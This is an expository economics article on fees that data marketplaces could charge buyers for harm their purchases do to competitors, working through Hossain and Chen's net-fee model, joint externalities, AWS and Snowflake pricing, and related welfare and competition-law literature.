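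The fee can still leave a firm worse off. Suppose purchases by B and C did A no harm, with everything else as before. Without a fee, the payoffs to A, B and C would be 9, −1 and −4. At an α of 1, A would still buy and pay a fee of 6, B would pay 3 for the harm to C, and C would stay out. The payoffs would then be 3, 2 and 0, so the total would rise from 4 to 5 but A's payoff would fall by 6. In the original example, A's payoff is the same with or without the fee because the fee stops two rivals from harming it.

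Firms may also disagree about the fee share. In the original example, A and B both do better at 0.5 than at 1, although the total is higher at 1. A share of 0.5 is already enough to stop C's purchase, and A and B pay for only half of the harm they do to C. If the three firms voted between the two levels, 0.5 would win two to one. A platform that earns most of its money from firms like A and B might also choose 0.5.

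Total welfare, which includes the seller's mark-up, is highest when both A and B buy, so by that measure the best α is between 1/3 and 5/6. A fee share of 1 excludes B unless the platform also corrects for the mark-up.

The platform does not need very accurate predictions in this case, since any charge between 5 and 9 leaves A as the only buyer. If α is 1 and the platform estimates the harm per purchase at 4, B would buy too and welfare would be 2. At an estimate of 10, nobody would buy and welfare would be 0. At an estimate of 8, only A would buy, which is the right outcome, but A would pay 8 and end up with 1, while B and C would each lose 3 and receive 4.

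Including all the victims on the platform matters more. If C doesn't use the platform, the predicted harm from A's or B's purchase is only the 3 that each does to the other. B buys because its net gain of 5 is more than 3. A and B owe each other the same amount, so their payments cancel, while C loses 6 without compensation. The three firms' total is 2 instead of 3.

### A simulation with random values

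No public dataset records both the prices in a data market and what the data are worth to buyers, so Hossain and Chen tested the fee on a simulated market modelled on AWS's. They took ten categories of data from AWS and created 177 sellers and 57 buyers spread across them. Buying data outside its own category brought a buyer no gain and did no harm. Within a category, Hossain and Chen drew gains and harms from a uniform distribution. Each buyer could order from at most 10 percent of the sellers in its category, to represent a limited budget. Categories averaged about 18 sellers, so most buyers could choose only one or two datasets.

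The simulation compared buyers' welfare under different fee shares (α) with their welfare when everyone chose the highest net gain. Welfare rose with α, and even a small α helped noticeably. Errors in the platform's predictions reduced welfare, especially when α was high. Hossain and Chen conclude that an α of 0.6 achieves most of the possible improvement without losing too much to prediction errors.

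This is a better result than the theorem guarantees, since at an α of 0.6 the limit on regret is still 40 percent of its original size. A simpler example suggests why. Suppose an order does harm of 5, and its net gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The buyer should place the order only if the gain is above 5. At an α of 0.6 and with exact predictions, the charge is 3, so the buyer orders by mistake only when the gain is between 3 and 5. These are also the mistakes that lose the least, because the gain nearly makes up for the harm.

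The next table shows the loss remaining at each fee share, as a percentage of the loss without a fee. In the last two columns, the platform's estimate of the harm is equally likely to be too low or too high.

| Fee share α | Estimate is 5 | Estimate is 3 or 7 | Estimate is 1 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 22% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 16% | 64% |

A fee of 60 percent of the estimated harm removes 84 percent of the loss when predictions are exact. Charging the full estimate is still better when prediction errors are moderate, but it is worse when they are large, because high estimates then exclude many worthwhile orders. A platform with poor predictions should therefore charge less than the full estimated harm.

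The simulation is weak evidence about real markets. It contains no real trades, and the size of the improvement depends on the ratio of harms to gains, which Hossain and Chen chose. If most data purchases do little harm to competitors, the fee would have little to correct. The simulation does suggest that the theorem's worst cases are unusual, at least when gains and harms are random and unrelated.

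### What AWS Data Exchange and Snowflake charge

The two marketplaces that Hossain and Chen use as examples both charge sellers when they make a sale. In January 2024, AWS (2024) announced that it was cutting its fee for publicly listed data subscriptions to 3 percent, and its current fee schedule still has that rate. For private offers, which sellers make to particular customers, the rate depends on the size of the contract.

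| Type of sale on AWS Data Exchange | Fee as a share of the contract's value before tax |
|---|---|
| Public offer | 3% |
| Private offer below $1 million | 3% |
| Private offer from $1 million to just under $10 million | 2% |
| Private offer of $10 million or more | 1.5% |
| Renewal of a private offer | 1.5% |

AWS adds half a percentage point for private offers that go through a reseller and one percentage point for sales to customers in South Korea.

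According to AWS's pricing page, buyers pay the seller's price plus the usual AWS charges for moving, storing and analysing the data. Sellers also pay for storage. A firm that shares data directly with another through a "data grant" pays about a dollar a day while the grant is active. These charges depend on contract value, storage, data transfer and time, but not on how a purchase affects the buyer's competitors.

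Snowflake works in much the same way. It deducts a transaction fee from the seller's payout, and sellers can look up the rate in its web interface. Under the terms Snowflake (2026) updated in March, the seller sets the price and receives it minus platform fees, taxes and any expenses Snowflake incurs on the seller's behalf. The formula includes no charge or credit for effects on other buyers. Buyers who pay by credit card pay no transaction fee, according to Snowflake's payment guide.

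A percentage fee is a poor substitute for a charge based on harm. Suppose one dataset sells for $100,000 and harms nobody, while another sells for $1,000 and costs the buyer's competitors $50,000. At 3 percent, the platform collects $3,000 on the first and $30 on the second. In the three-firm example, a 3 percent fee is 0.06 per copy, compared with harm of 6. Even if the seller raised its price to recover the whole fee, all three firms would still buy.

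Percentage fees can also keep useful sellers away. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) analyses a platform that takes a share of the price instead of the profit because it cannot observe sellers' costs, and finds that sellers with higher costs are less likely to join. For example, a seller with a cost of 9 and a price of 10 would lose 1 on every sale if the platform took 20 percent. This matters less for data, because another copy costs almost nothing and the rates on AWS are low.

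Some recent designs for data markets keep the percentage fee. *TripleWin* (2025) models a market that links data sellers, firms that train machine-learning models, and those firms' customers. The platform takes the same percentage of every payment, and the model gives the highest percentage the platform can charge before customers refuse to pay the resulting prices. The fee raises revenue and is unrelated to harm among buyers.

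Real marketplaces also give sellers more control than Hossain and Chen's model, in which every buyer pays the same fixed price and sellers cannot turn anyone away. Snowflake's *Pricing plans and offers* describes private offers with prices and terms negotiated for individual customers, and AWS has private offers too. Sellers on AWS Data Exchange can also vet potential subscribers, who then have to give their name, company, email address and intended use of the data, according to an AWS guide. A platform that charged for harm would need much of this information about every buyer, and would also have to find out which other firms the buyer competes with.

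## When harm depends on what both buyers own

In the three-firm example, the net fee compensates B and C for A's purchase. This does not encourage them to buy wastefully, because nothing they buy changes how much A's purchase hurts them. But when two retailers sell to the same public, the harm depends on what both of them buy. If both buy the same list of likely customers, they send offers to the same people and take business from each other. If they buy different lists, or only one of them buys, this does not happen. Hossain and Chen call this a joint externality, or joint harm. A retailer can avoid joint harm by changing its own order.

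### The model with joint harm

Everything in the model stays the same except the harm. The loss that buyer j causes buyer i is now eᵢⱼ(γᵢ, γⱼ), which depends on both orders, and the fee is

Tᵢ = α Σⱼ≠ᵢ [êⱼᵢ(γᵢ, γⱼ) − êᵢⱼ(γᵢ, γⱼ)].

Separate harm is the special case in which buyer i's own order makes no difference to eᵢⱼ.

Buyers generally no longer have a dominant strategy, because the best list for one retailer depends on which list the other is buying. The platform also can't show the charge for an order next to its price, since the charge depends on orders not yet placed. Buyers have to guess what they will owe, though a retailer that renews its data every year could base its guess on last year's orders.

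Hossain and Chen therefore use a weaker standard of stability. In an ε-equilibrium, no buyer could gain more than ε by changing its order while the other buyers keep theirs. When ε is 0, this is an ordinary pure Nash equilibrium.

### Two bad markets without a fee

Proposition 2 shows that without a fee there may be no equilibrium, not even an approximate one. Suppose an established retailer, the leader, wants data that its imitator lacks, while the imitator wants whatever data the leader has. There are two lists, and each gives either retailer a net gain of 1. The leader loses 1 if they own the same list, and the imitator loses 1 if they own different lists. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

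| | Imitator buys list 1 | Imitator buys list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader buys list 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Leader buys list 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In every cell, one of the two retailers would gain 1 by switching, so no pure ε-equilibrium exists for any ε below 1. Hossain and Chen set the numbers so that any other order is worse for both. The retailers could toss coins and average 0.5 each, but a pure equilibrium does not allow randomizing. Switching does not reduce the buyers' total, which is 1 in every cell, so the example shows that a market can be unstable but not that instability is harmful.

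Proposition 3 covers markets that reach a stable outcome, and shows that this outcome can be about as bad as the scale permits. Suppose ten buyers choose between orders a and b, each with a net gain of 1. Nine of them are alike. Each of these nine loses about 0.11 for every other buyer that orders a, whichever order it places itself. For every other buyer that orders b, it loses only about 0.001 if it orders a itself and about 0.002 if it orders b. Ordering a therefore protects a buyer slightly better but does far more damage to everyone else. The tenth buyer does slightly worse if it orders b while the others order a, so it orders a too.

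All ten buyers order a, each loses 0.99, and their total welfare is 0.1. If they had all ordered b, the total would have been 9.82. With more extreme numbers, the welfare regret approaches n, as it can with separate harm.

### How the net fee weighs harm

If the platform's predictions are exact, a buyer's payoff under the net fee simplifies to

payoff = net gain − (1 − α) × (harm suffered) − α × (harm caused).

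Without a fee, the buyer considers only the harm it suffers. When α is 1, the platform repays all of the buyer's losses, so the buyer considers only the harm it causes and has no reason to protect itself. When α is 0.5, the buyer gives half weight to each kind of harm.

With separate harm, a buyer can't affect the harm it suffers, so only the weight it puts on the harm it causes matters. With joint harm, a buyer's order can change both the harm it causes and the harm it suffers. To maximise the buyers' total, the buyer would have to give each a weight of 1, but under the net fee the two weights always add up to 1.

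Even so, the net fee can steady the market. Theorem 6 (Theorem 5 in the conference version) proves that an ε-equilibrium always exists under the fee, with

ε = 2|α − 0.5| × (imbalance of harm) + (prediction error).

A buyer's imbalance is a sum over its rivals. Each rival contributes the largest difference, across all pairs of orders, between the predicted harm in one direction and the predicted harm in the other. The error term depends on how much the platform's errors differ between the two directions. If the platform overestimates the harm by the same amount in both directions, the errors cancel.

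With exact predictions, ε is therefore 0 when α is 0.5, and an exact pure equilibrium exists. ε is also 0 at every α if rivals always harm each other equally.

With a fee, the leader gets α when the two buyers own the same list and 1 − α when they don't, and the imitator gets the reverse. At an α of 0.4, the buyer with the lower payoff can gain only 0.2 by switching. At 0.5, both always get 0.5, so neither has a reason to switch. At 1, the leader profits from being copied, so the chase resumes with the leader pursuing the imitator. In every case, the gain from switching is |1 − 2α|, which is exactly the theorem's limit.

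### Potential games

The proof uses the idea of a potential game. In such a game, all participants' choices together determine a single number, called the potential. When one participant alone changes its choice, the potential changes by the same amount as that participant's payoff.

If there are finitely many outcomes, one of them has the highest potential. That outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium, because anyone who gained by changing only their own choice would raise the potential further. Participants can also reach an equilibrium by taking turns switching to better choices. Each switch raises the potential, so they cannot cycle as the leader and the imitator do.

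When α is 0.5 and predictions are exact, the data market is a potential game with

potential = (all net gains) − ½ × (all harm).

Suppose buyer i changes its order. This changes its net gain and the harm that it and its rivals do to each other, but not the harm that other buyers do to one another. The potential therefore changes by the change in i's net gain minus half the change in the total harm that i suffers and causes, which is also the change in i's payoff. At other values of α, the changes in potential and payoff differ, more so if the harm is lopsided, and this difference produces the first part of ε.

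Theorem 7 adds that one such ε-equilibrium has welfare regret of at most n/2. Hossain and Chen prove this by starting at the best outcome and following the buyers as they take turns improving their own payoffs. There is also a shorter route. Let G and H be the total net gain and total harm at the outcome with the highest potential, and let G\* and H\* be the same totals at the outcome with the highest welfare. By definition,

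G − H/2 ≥ G\* − H\*/2.

Rearranging gives

(G\* − H\*) − (G − H) ≤ (H − H\*)/2.

The left side is the welfare regret, so the regret is at most half the extra harm. On Hossain and Chen's scale, each buyer causes harm of at most 1, so total harm is at most n and the regret is at most n/2.

The ten-buyer market does much better. At an α of 0.5, everyone ordering b becomes an equilibrium, with a total of 9.82. If one of the nine similar buyers switched to a, its payoff would fall from about 0.98 to 0.50 because it would have to pay for half of the harm it did. Everyone ordering a is no longer an equilibrium.

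Theorem 7 describes only one equilibrium, and a market may have others that are worse. Its guarantee is also weak when α is far from 0.5 and harm is lopsided. If the data are worth 5 and a buyer could gain 6 by deviating, the outcome is hardly stable.

### Two retailers with net gains of 5 and 4

The next two cases are calculated from Hossain and Chen's definitions and do not appear in their paper. Retailer 1 has a net gain of 5 from a dataset, and Retailer 2 has a net gain of 4. Harm occurs only if both buy, and the platform predicts that harm exactly.

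In the first case, each retailer loses 3 if both buy.

| Who buys | Retailer 1's payoff | Retailer 2's payoff | Buyers' welfare | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retailer 1 only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Retailer 2 only | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Each retailer does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy. Welfare is then 3, but it would be 5 if Retailer 2 stayed out. The net fee doesn't change this, because each retailer causes exactly as much harm as it suffers, which makes both fees zero at every α. The last column shows the same failure, since the potential counts only half of the harm and is therefore highest when both buy.

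This result is awkward for the net fee because retailers competing for the same customers are Hossain and Chen's own example of joint harm, and such competition is often likely to hurt both sides about equally. The loss can be large. If each retailer had a net gain of 1 and lost 0.99 when both bought, both would still buy, for a total of 0.02 instead of the 1 they would get if only one bought. With many such pairs in different towns, the regret would be close to n/2. No better guarantee than Theorem 7 is therefore possible for all markets, and no choice of α would help in this one.

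If both buy in the second case, Retailer 2 loses 6 and Retailer 1 loses nothing. Perhaps Retailer 1 has the stronger brand and wins every customer they both approach.

| Fee share α | Retailer 1's payoff if both buy | Retailer 2's payoff if both buy | Who buys | Buyers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | Retailer 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Both | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | Retailer 2 | 4 |

Without a fee, Retailer 1 buys whatever Retailer 2 does. Retailer 2 would lose by buying too, so it stays out, which is the best outcome for the two together. At an α of 0.5, the platform takes 3 from Retailer 1 and gives it to Retailer 2. This halves the harm Retailer 2 bears, so it buys too, and welfare falls to 3. The payoffs are now the same as in the first case because the fee has split the harm equally.

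When α is 1, the platform repays Retailer 2's whole loss, so Retailer 2 buys regardless of what its rival does. Retailer 1 would then have to pay 6 for a net gain of 5, so it stays out, and only the retailer that values the data less buys them. Welfare is 5 when α is below 1/3, 3 when it is between 1/3 and 5/6, and 4 when it is above 5/6.

### A gross fee, without the rebate

Under a gross fee, the platform repays none of a buyer's losses:

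payoff = net gain − harm suffered − harm caused.

Both kinds of harm now count in full. When a buyer changes its order, its payoff and the buyers' welfare before fees change by the same amount, because harm between other buyers is unaffected. Welfare before fees is therefore the potential function. If the predictions are exact, the outcome with the highest welfare is a pure Nash equilibrium, whether harm is joint or separate.

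In both cases, buying together would now leave Retailer 1 with −1 and Retailer 2 with −2, so they no longer both buy. But there are two equilibria, one where Retailer 1 buys alone, for a total of 5, and one where Retailer 2 buys alone, for a total of 4. If Retailer 1 expects Retailer 2 to buy, it stays out. In the second case, having no fee was safer because it guaranteed the total of 5.

The gap between equilibria can be much wider. Suppose one retailer is in the east of a city and the other in the west, and each can afford one list. A list of local customers brings a net gain of 5, and a list from the other side of the city brings 1. If both own the same list, each loses 6. The total gain is highest, at 10, when each buys its local list. But if each has bought the other's local list, the total is only 2 and neither gains by switching. A retailer that switched would gain 4, but it would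 lose 6 because both would then own the same list, and owe another 6 in fees. The net fee would not make switching worthwhile either, since it is zero whenever the harm to each is equal.

The platform could recommend the best outcome, and no buyer would gain by being the only one to depart from it. But the platform would have to know the buyers' net gains to identify that outcome.

With three or more firms, the platform can return the money from a gross fee without changing anyone's incentives, as long as no firm's share depends on its own orders. For example, the platform could give C the fee A pays for harming B, since C's purchases don't affect that harm. The payments would then add up to zero, as under the net fee. But C would gain whenever A hurt B, while B would get nothing for that loss.

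### The argument for charging half

Hossain and Chen call an α close to 0.5 a "silver bullet". At that level, joint harm no longer prevents an exact equilibrium, and the limit on regret is n/2, compared with n without a fee. The limit for separate harm at an α of 0.5 is also n/2, so a platform gets the same guarantee without knowing which kind of harm it faces.

The retailers' cases are consistent with these results. At 0.5, both cases have an exact equilibrium, and each loses 2 compared with the best outcome. This is within the limit of 3, which is half of the extra harm. The fee halves the largest possible loss across all markets, but it can still create a loss in a market that had none, as it does when only Retailer 2 suffers.

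The results were more favourable when Hossain and Chen reran their simulated market with joint harm, letting buyers take turns choosing their best order until the market settled near an equilibrium. Welfare improved most when α was close to 0.5, and the improvement shrank roughly symmetrically on either side. Prediction errors had a less clear effect than with separate harm.

Part of the measured improvement probably does not come from the fee. Hossain and Chen explain in their slides that the market might have no equilibrium without a fee, so they compared each result with what happens if every buyer chooses the order with the highest net gain, ignoring even the harm to themselves. Buyers facing joint harm would avoid some of it without any fee, so it is fairer to compare the results at 0.5 with those at 0.

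The peak at 0.5 is also partly a result of the random numbers. If the harm in one direction is unrelated to the harm in the other, a buyer who considers only one of them often misjudges which order does the least damage overall. At 0.5, the buyer counts both equally, so it ranks the damage correctly even though it counts only half of the total. In real markets, the harms in the two directions may be closely related. If they are nearly equal, the net fee has almost no effect, as in the first retail case.

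On this evidence, 0.5 is a reasonable choice for a platform that must use a net fee and knows little about who harms whom. Where joint harm is common, dropping the rebate looks more promising, if the platform can steer buyers towards the better equilibrium.

### Paying victims who could avoid the harm

Coase raised the problem with the rebate long before data markets existed, in his example of a rancher and a farmer. Suppose a field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, so the farmer earns $2. A neighbour's cattle then trample $3 worth of the crop each year. The field now yields $9 of crops at a cost of $10, so the farmer should leave it empty. But if the rancher has to pay the farmer for the damage, the farmer still earns $2 and keeps planting.

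Coase's solution was for the rancher to pay the farmer to stop planting. The rancher would pay up to $3 to avoid the damages, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. Coase wrote that without the possibility of such a deal, compensation would lead to too much cultivation and too little cattle-raising. The second retail case at an α of 1 has the same structure. Retailer 2, like the farmer, carries on because someone else covers its loss, and Retailer 1 gives up a more valuable activity. If the two can bargain, Retailer 1 could restore the best outcome by paying Retailer 2 between 4 and 5 to stay out.

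Compensation can even lead people to expose themselves to harm they would otherwise avoid. Coase imagined a strip of land where a $10 crop would cost $11 to grow and cattle would trample all of it. Without the cattle, nobody would plant there. With compensation, the farmer can plant at a loss of $1, collect $10 from the rancher for the damage, and then ask for money to stop planting. Coase expected this to be temporary, because both sides would want to settle. The problem could last longer if a platform overestimated harm. If it repaid Retailer 2 a predicted loss of 8 when the true loss was 6, Retailer 2 would buy even a dataset with a net gain of −1.

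Other economists thought that efficiency sometimes requires compensating victims. In a 1975 book, Baumol and Oates distinguished between harm that everyone suffers at once, like smoky air, and "depletable" harm, where whatever falls on one person no longer falls on anyone else. They recommended charging the polluter in both cases, but paying victims only when the harm is depletable, at the same price per unit that the polluter pays.

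Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, replied that the need for compensation depends on whether victims can control their exposure without cost, not on whether the externality is depletable. Acid rain is depletable, because each pound of sulphur that falls on one farm cannot fall on another. But farmers don't choose how much they receive, so paying them per pound would not change what they do. Baumol and Oates had reached a different answer because their equations assume that victims choose the amount, in which case a price can persuade them to accept the right quantity. A landfill that takes in waste for a fee is probably closer to this case.

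The same objection seems to apply to Tybout (1972), in *Public Investment Criteria for Water Oriented Recreation in the Lake Erie Basin*. Tybout argued against Coase that polluters generally have to pay victims, because an industry that had to bribe polluters would rarely remain profitable. Tybout describes a downstream industry that receives pollution involuntarily, but in the model that industry faces a price per unit and chooses how much pollution to take.

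Freeman treated costly precautions separately, such as insulating a house against aircraft noise or spreading lime on a garden to counter acid rain. The tax should then reflect the damage that remains after people take sensible precautions, and efficiency still does not require compensating them. Retailer 2 is in a similar position, since it can avoid a loss of 6 only by giving up a net gain of 4. Its exposure also does not shield other firms, so there is no reason to pay it to accept more exposure. Efficiency therefore does not require compensating it under either Freeman's test or Baumol and Oates's.

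The rebate in the net fee can do damage here because it depends on Retailer 2's loss. Retailer 2 can reduce that loss to zero by not buying, but then it receives no payment. Freeman's farmers, by contrast, would receive a payment based on the amount of sulphur, which they can't change. To help Retailer 2, the platform could instead pay it a fixed sum of 2, whether or not it buys. Retailer 2 would be better off and would still stay out, because buying alongside Retailer 1 would still cost it 2.

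## Whether rivals' lost profits should count as harm

The net fee treats every dollar a retailer loses to a better-informed rival as harm, but some of that money may go to customers. If two shops buy the same list of households and undercut each other, the households save what the shops lose on each discount. A fee based on the whole loss can protect the shops from competition.

### Two shops and a list of households

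Suppose shops A and B sell the same product at whole-dollar prices, and it costs them nothing to make. Each has three customers who would pay up to $3, and a seventh person would pay only $2. Both shops charge $3, so each earns $9 and the seventh person doesn't buy.

A platform now offers a list of local households, assumed free for simplicity. A shop with the list can advertise a price cut to everyone, while a shop without it can reach only its own customers, who would have bought anyway. If only A has the list, it cuts its price to $2 and wins the seventh person and one of B's customers. A then earns $10 from five people, and B earns $6 from the two who stay. B could not earn more by cutting its own price. If both shops have the list, both charge $2. Each keeps its three customers and has an even chance of winning the seventh, so each earns $7 on average.

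| Profits of A and B | B lacks the list | B has the list |
|---|---|---|
| A lacks the list | 9 and 9 | 6 and 10 |
| A has the list | 10 and 6 | 7 and 7 |

Getting the list raises a shop's own profit by $1 and lowers its rival's by $3, whether or not the rival also gets it. Both shops therefore get it, and their joint profit falls by $4. Their six original customers save $1 each, which adds $6 to consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

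Any fee share above 1/3 makes the list cost more than the $1 it earns, so neither shop takes it.

| | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee: both shops have the list | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Fee: neither shop has the list | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The fee raises buyers' welfare by 4 but lowers total welfare by 2, because the seventh person no longer gets a product that costs nothing to make.

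The fee is not wrong to count B's loss. Suppose instead that the list let A win a customer who earned B $3 and would earn A $5, because A has lower costs, and that the customer paid the same price at either shop. A would pay the fee of $3 and still take the list, which is the right outcome. The fee fails in the original example because customers also gain, and nobody credits A for that. If only A has the list, B loses $3 and the four people who used to pay $3 save $4. The correct charge is

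rivals' loss − consumers' gain = 3 − 4 = −1,

which is a small subsidy.

### Contests for a fixed prize

In some markets, consumers gain nothing when one firm beats another. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that information can be very profitable for one person but worthless to society as a whole.

In Hirshleifer's example, identical people will each receive 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. They can trade claims in advance. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. Someone who privately learns that the year will be good can sell claims to 80 bad-year units for 40 units of today's corn and use them to buy claims to another 133 good-year units. The harvest is no larger, so everyone else together has 133 units less. If everybody had heard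 the news at once, prices would have adjusted and each person would have ended up with the same amount of corn as before.

Public news becomes useful when people can change what they produce. Suppose everyone can give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 more units next year, but must choose whether the extra corn arrives only if the year is good or only if it is bad. At the original prices, the bad-year investment is worth 1.25 and the good-year investment is worth 0.75, so everyone chooses the bad year. Public news that the year will be good would make them all switch. But a person who learns this privately still invests for the bad year, because other people don't know that the bad-year corn will never arrive and will pay 1.25 for it.

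Disagreement about who will win can increase the waste. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners each expect to win $90, they would still split the cost of running it.

Firms that buy data to trade ahead of others can be in the same position. Suppose early news earns a trader $10, all at other traders' expense, and using it takes $1 of staff time and computing. The trader gains $9, but traders' combined profits fall by $1. A charge for the full $10 would prevent this waste, so here lost profits are the right measure of harm. A charge of 60 percent, the level that did well in Hossain and Chen's simulation, would not prevent it, because the trader would still keep $3.

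In *Open Data and Financial Market Quality*, however, Cong, Li and Zheng (2025) distinguish data about an asset's worth from data about other people's orders. In their model, selling data about an asset's worth more widely makes prices more accurate and lets people trade larger amounts without moving the price. Order data are profitable for traders but do not make prices more accurate, and they make trading more expensive for others. A seller with a monopoly on both would withhold the order data to protect its sales of the other kind. With two or more competing sellers, every trader gets both, because each seller bears only part of the damage to those sales. The case for a fee is therefore stronger for order data than for data about an asset's worth.

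### Sales that rivals would have made anyway

A contest can also waste money in ordinary product markets. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, consider firms that must pay a set-up cost to enter a market. A new firm takes some sales from existing firms, an effect they call business stealing. Those sales make entry look more valuable than it is, because the customers would have bought the product anyway.

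When one more small firm enters, total welfare changes by approximately

the entrant's profit − (markup × sales that rivals lose).

Suppose an entrant earns a $5 profit after set-up costs, and its rivals sell 6 fewer units, each with a $2 markup. The rivals lose $12, so total welfare falls by $7, but the firm enters anyway. If competition had pushed the price down to marginal cost, the rivals would have no markup to lose.

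The formula excludes rivals' losses from lower prices because their customers gain the same amount. If the entrant costs its rivals $8 through lower prices on what they still sell and $12 through lost sales, the right charge is $12. A platform could divide the losses from a data purchase in the same way, but a large buyer may also cut prices for its own customers, as shop A did, and the platform would have to credit the buyer for that.

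Many extra firms can enter. With a straight-line demand curve, constant unit costs and firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 when eight would be best. The loss is more modest, at 7.8 percent of the market's potential surplus in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second. Mankiw and Whinston conclude that a tax on entry would help in this market. But if customers value variety, a new firm benefits them in ways it cannot charge for, and too few firms may enter. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, a study of 135 American metropolitan areas, also points out that lower prices or greater variety can offset business stealing.

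For data buyers, the set-up cost is mostly the staff and computers they need to use the data. If ten firms each build the same model to pursue the same customers, much of that spending may be wasted.

### How data sales affect consumers

Economic models disagree about whether consumers gain when competing firms buy data. Much depends on what the data reveal.

If firms have data on which firm each customer prefers, they can offer discounts to customers who prefer a rival. In a 2019 model by Rodrigo Montes, Wilfried Sand-Zantman and Tommaso Valletti, consumers do best when both competing firms have such data, and industry profit is highest when only one does. Constantatos and Martis (2025), in *Data Purchase and Third Degree Price Discrimination in Duopoly*, summarise that result and reach the opposite one for data that reveal how much people are willing to pay. In their preliminary model,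 customers can vary how much they buy, and both firms use the data to charge more to customers who are willing to pay more.

The size of the effect depends on how similar the products are and how much customers differ. If the products are moderately close substitutes (θ = 0.5 in the model) and the least eager customers value them half as much as the most eager, the formulas imply that giving both firms the data raises joint profit by 3.7 percent but reduces consumer surplus by 4.3 percent and total welfare by 0.4 percent. A firm that has the data also earns slightly more when its rival gets them. A gross fee based on harm between buyers would therefore be a small subsidy for purchases that reduce total welfare.

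Two papers also find that consumers can lose. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) analyses price-setting firms with private information about demand. When the firms share some of this information through an intermediary, profits and total welfare rise but consumer surplus falls. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (2026) builds on an earlier comparison of markets where firms can and cannot tell loyal customers from those who might switch. Telling these customers apart hurts consumers if the firms are nearly equal but, under a fairly mild condition on demand, helps consumers if the firms are unequal enough.

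Data can also help consumers by increasing output. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) studies products such as robots, which improve as firms collect data from their use. Pooling the data makes every firm more productive, but the extra output lowers the price, so firms may prefer not to share. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output and pooling raises the output of each of two firms from 3 to 4. Joint revenue falls from 24 to 16, but consumer surplus rises from 18 to 32.

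Data sellers may already restrict sales to protect their customers' profits. *Selling strategic information in digital competitive markets* (Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck, 2021) finds that a data broker withholds information about some consumers to soften competition between the firms it supplies. *Data brokers competition, synergic datasets, and endogenous information value* (Abrardi, Cambini and Pino, 2025) finds similar behaviour when two brokers compete. The brokers sell less data, at higher prices, when their datasets work especially well together. Expensive data can then keep firms out of the market and harm consumers. In these models, a fee for rivals' losses would reinforce a restriction that already benefits the brokers.

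A seller that competes with its own customer has an even stronger reason to withhold information. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a seller does so if its loss from the buyer's better decisions exceeds the information's value to the buyer. A full charge for harm between the two firms would have the same result. The model does not include competition on price or quantity, so it leaves out any gain to consumers.

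### When firms compete on accuracy

Firms can also use data to make better recommendations. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) measures user welfare by the share of users for whom at least one firm makes an accurate prediction. In its experiments, competition among only a few firms quickly raised that share to its maximum.

Protecting market shares can limit such gains. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, define social welfare as the sum of firms' profits, which, like Hossain and Chen's measure, leaves out consumers. They propose a data-sharing contract that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage and keeps relative market shares constant.

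Suppose two firms have recommendation models with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4, and either could reach 0.75 with all the data. In the simplest version of the economic model, customers choose between the firms in proportion to accuracy, then buy with a probability equal to the chosen firm's accuracy. A firm's profit is its chance of making a sale.

| | Accuracies | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit | Total |
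|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Proposed contract | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Full sharing | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The larger firm prefers the proposed contract, under which 65 percent of customers find something they want to buy. Full sharing would raise that to 75 percent, but the larger firm gains little from it. The realistic alternative to the contract might therefore be no sharing, which is much worse.

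Payments between rivals might also persuade firms to share. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, find that data-sharing arrangements can break down when customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy, because some group of firms can always do better by leaving. A stable arrangement exists if firms that share data also divide their revenue equally. But dividing revenue equally would give each firm less reason to win customers from the others.

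### Which losses a platform should charge for

To tell whether a data purchase was wasteful, a platform needs to know how prices, product quality and total sales changed, as well as how much profit rivals lost. Lost profits overstate the harm if prices fall or new customers buy, but they are a much better guide if customers only move from one firm to another at the same price and get nothing better. In that case, the waste is greatest where firms spend heavily on using the data.

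On these criteria, a fee makes the most sense for data that help traders exploit other people's orders, and the least sense for data that retailers use to offer discounts. Data that improve recommendations are harder to judge because people often don't pay for recommendations directly, so the platform would have to estimate what the improvement is worth to users.

### Competition law and payments to rivals

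For the two shops, the fee has the same effect as an agreement not to advertise discounts. That could interest a competition authority, especially if the shops had helped design the fee. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. It allows exceptions under several conditions, including that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, but the shops' customers would get none.

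It is less clear whether a fee that a platform sets by itself would count as an agreement between its buyers. Mankiw and Whinston quote the economist F. M. Scherer's view that firms may lawfully avoid price competition because they fear retaliation, provided they decide independently. Buyers who face a fee still make their own decisions, but under a common scheme that pays them when rivals take their business.

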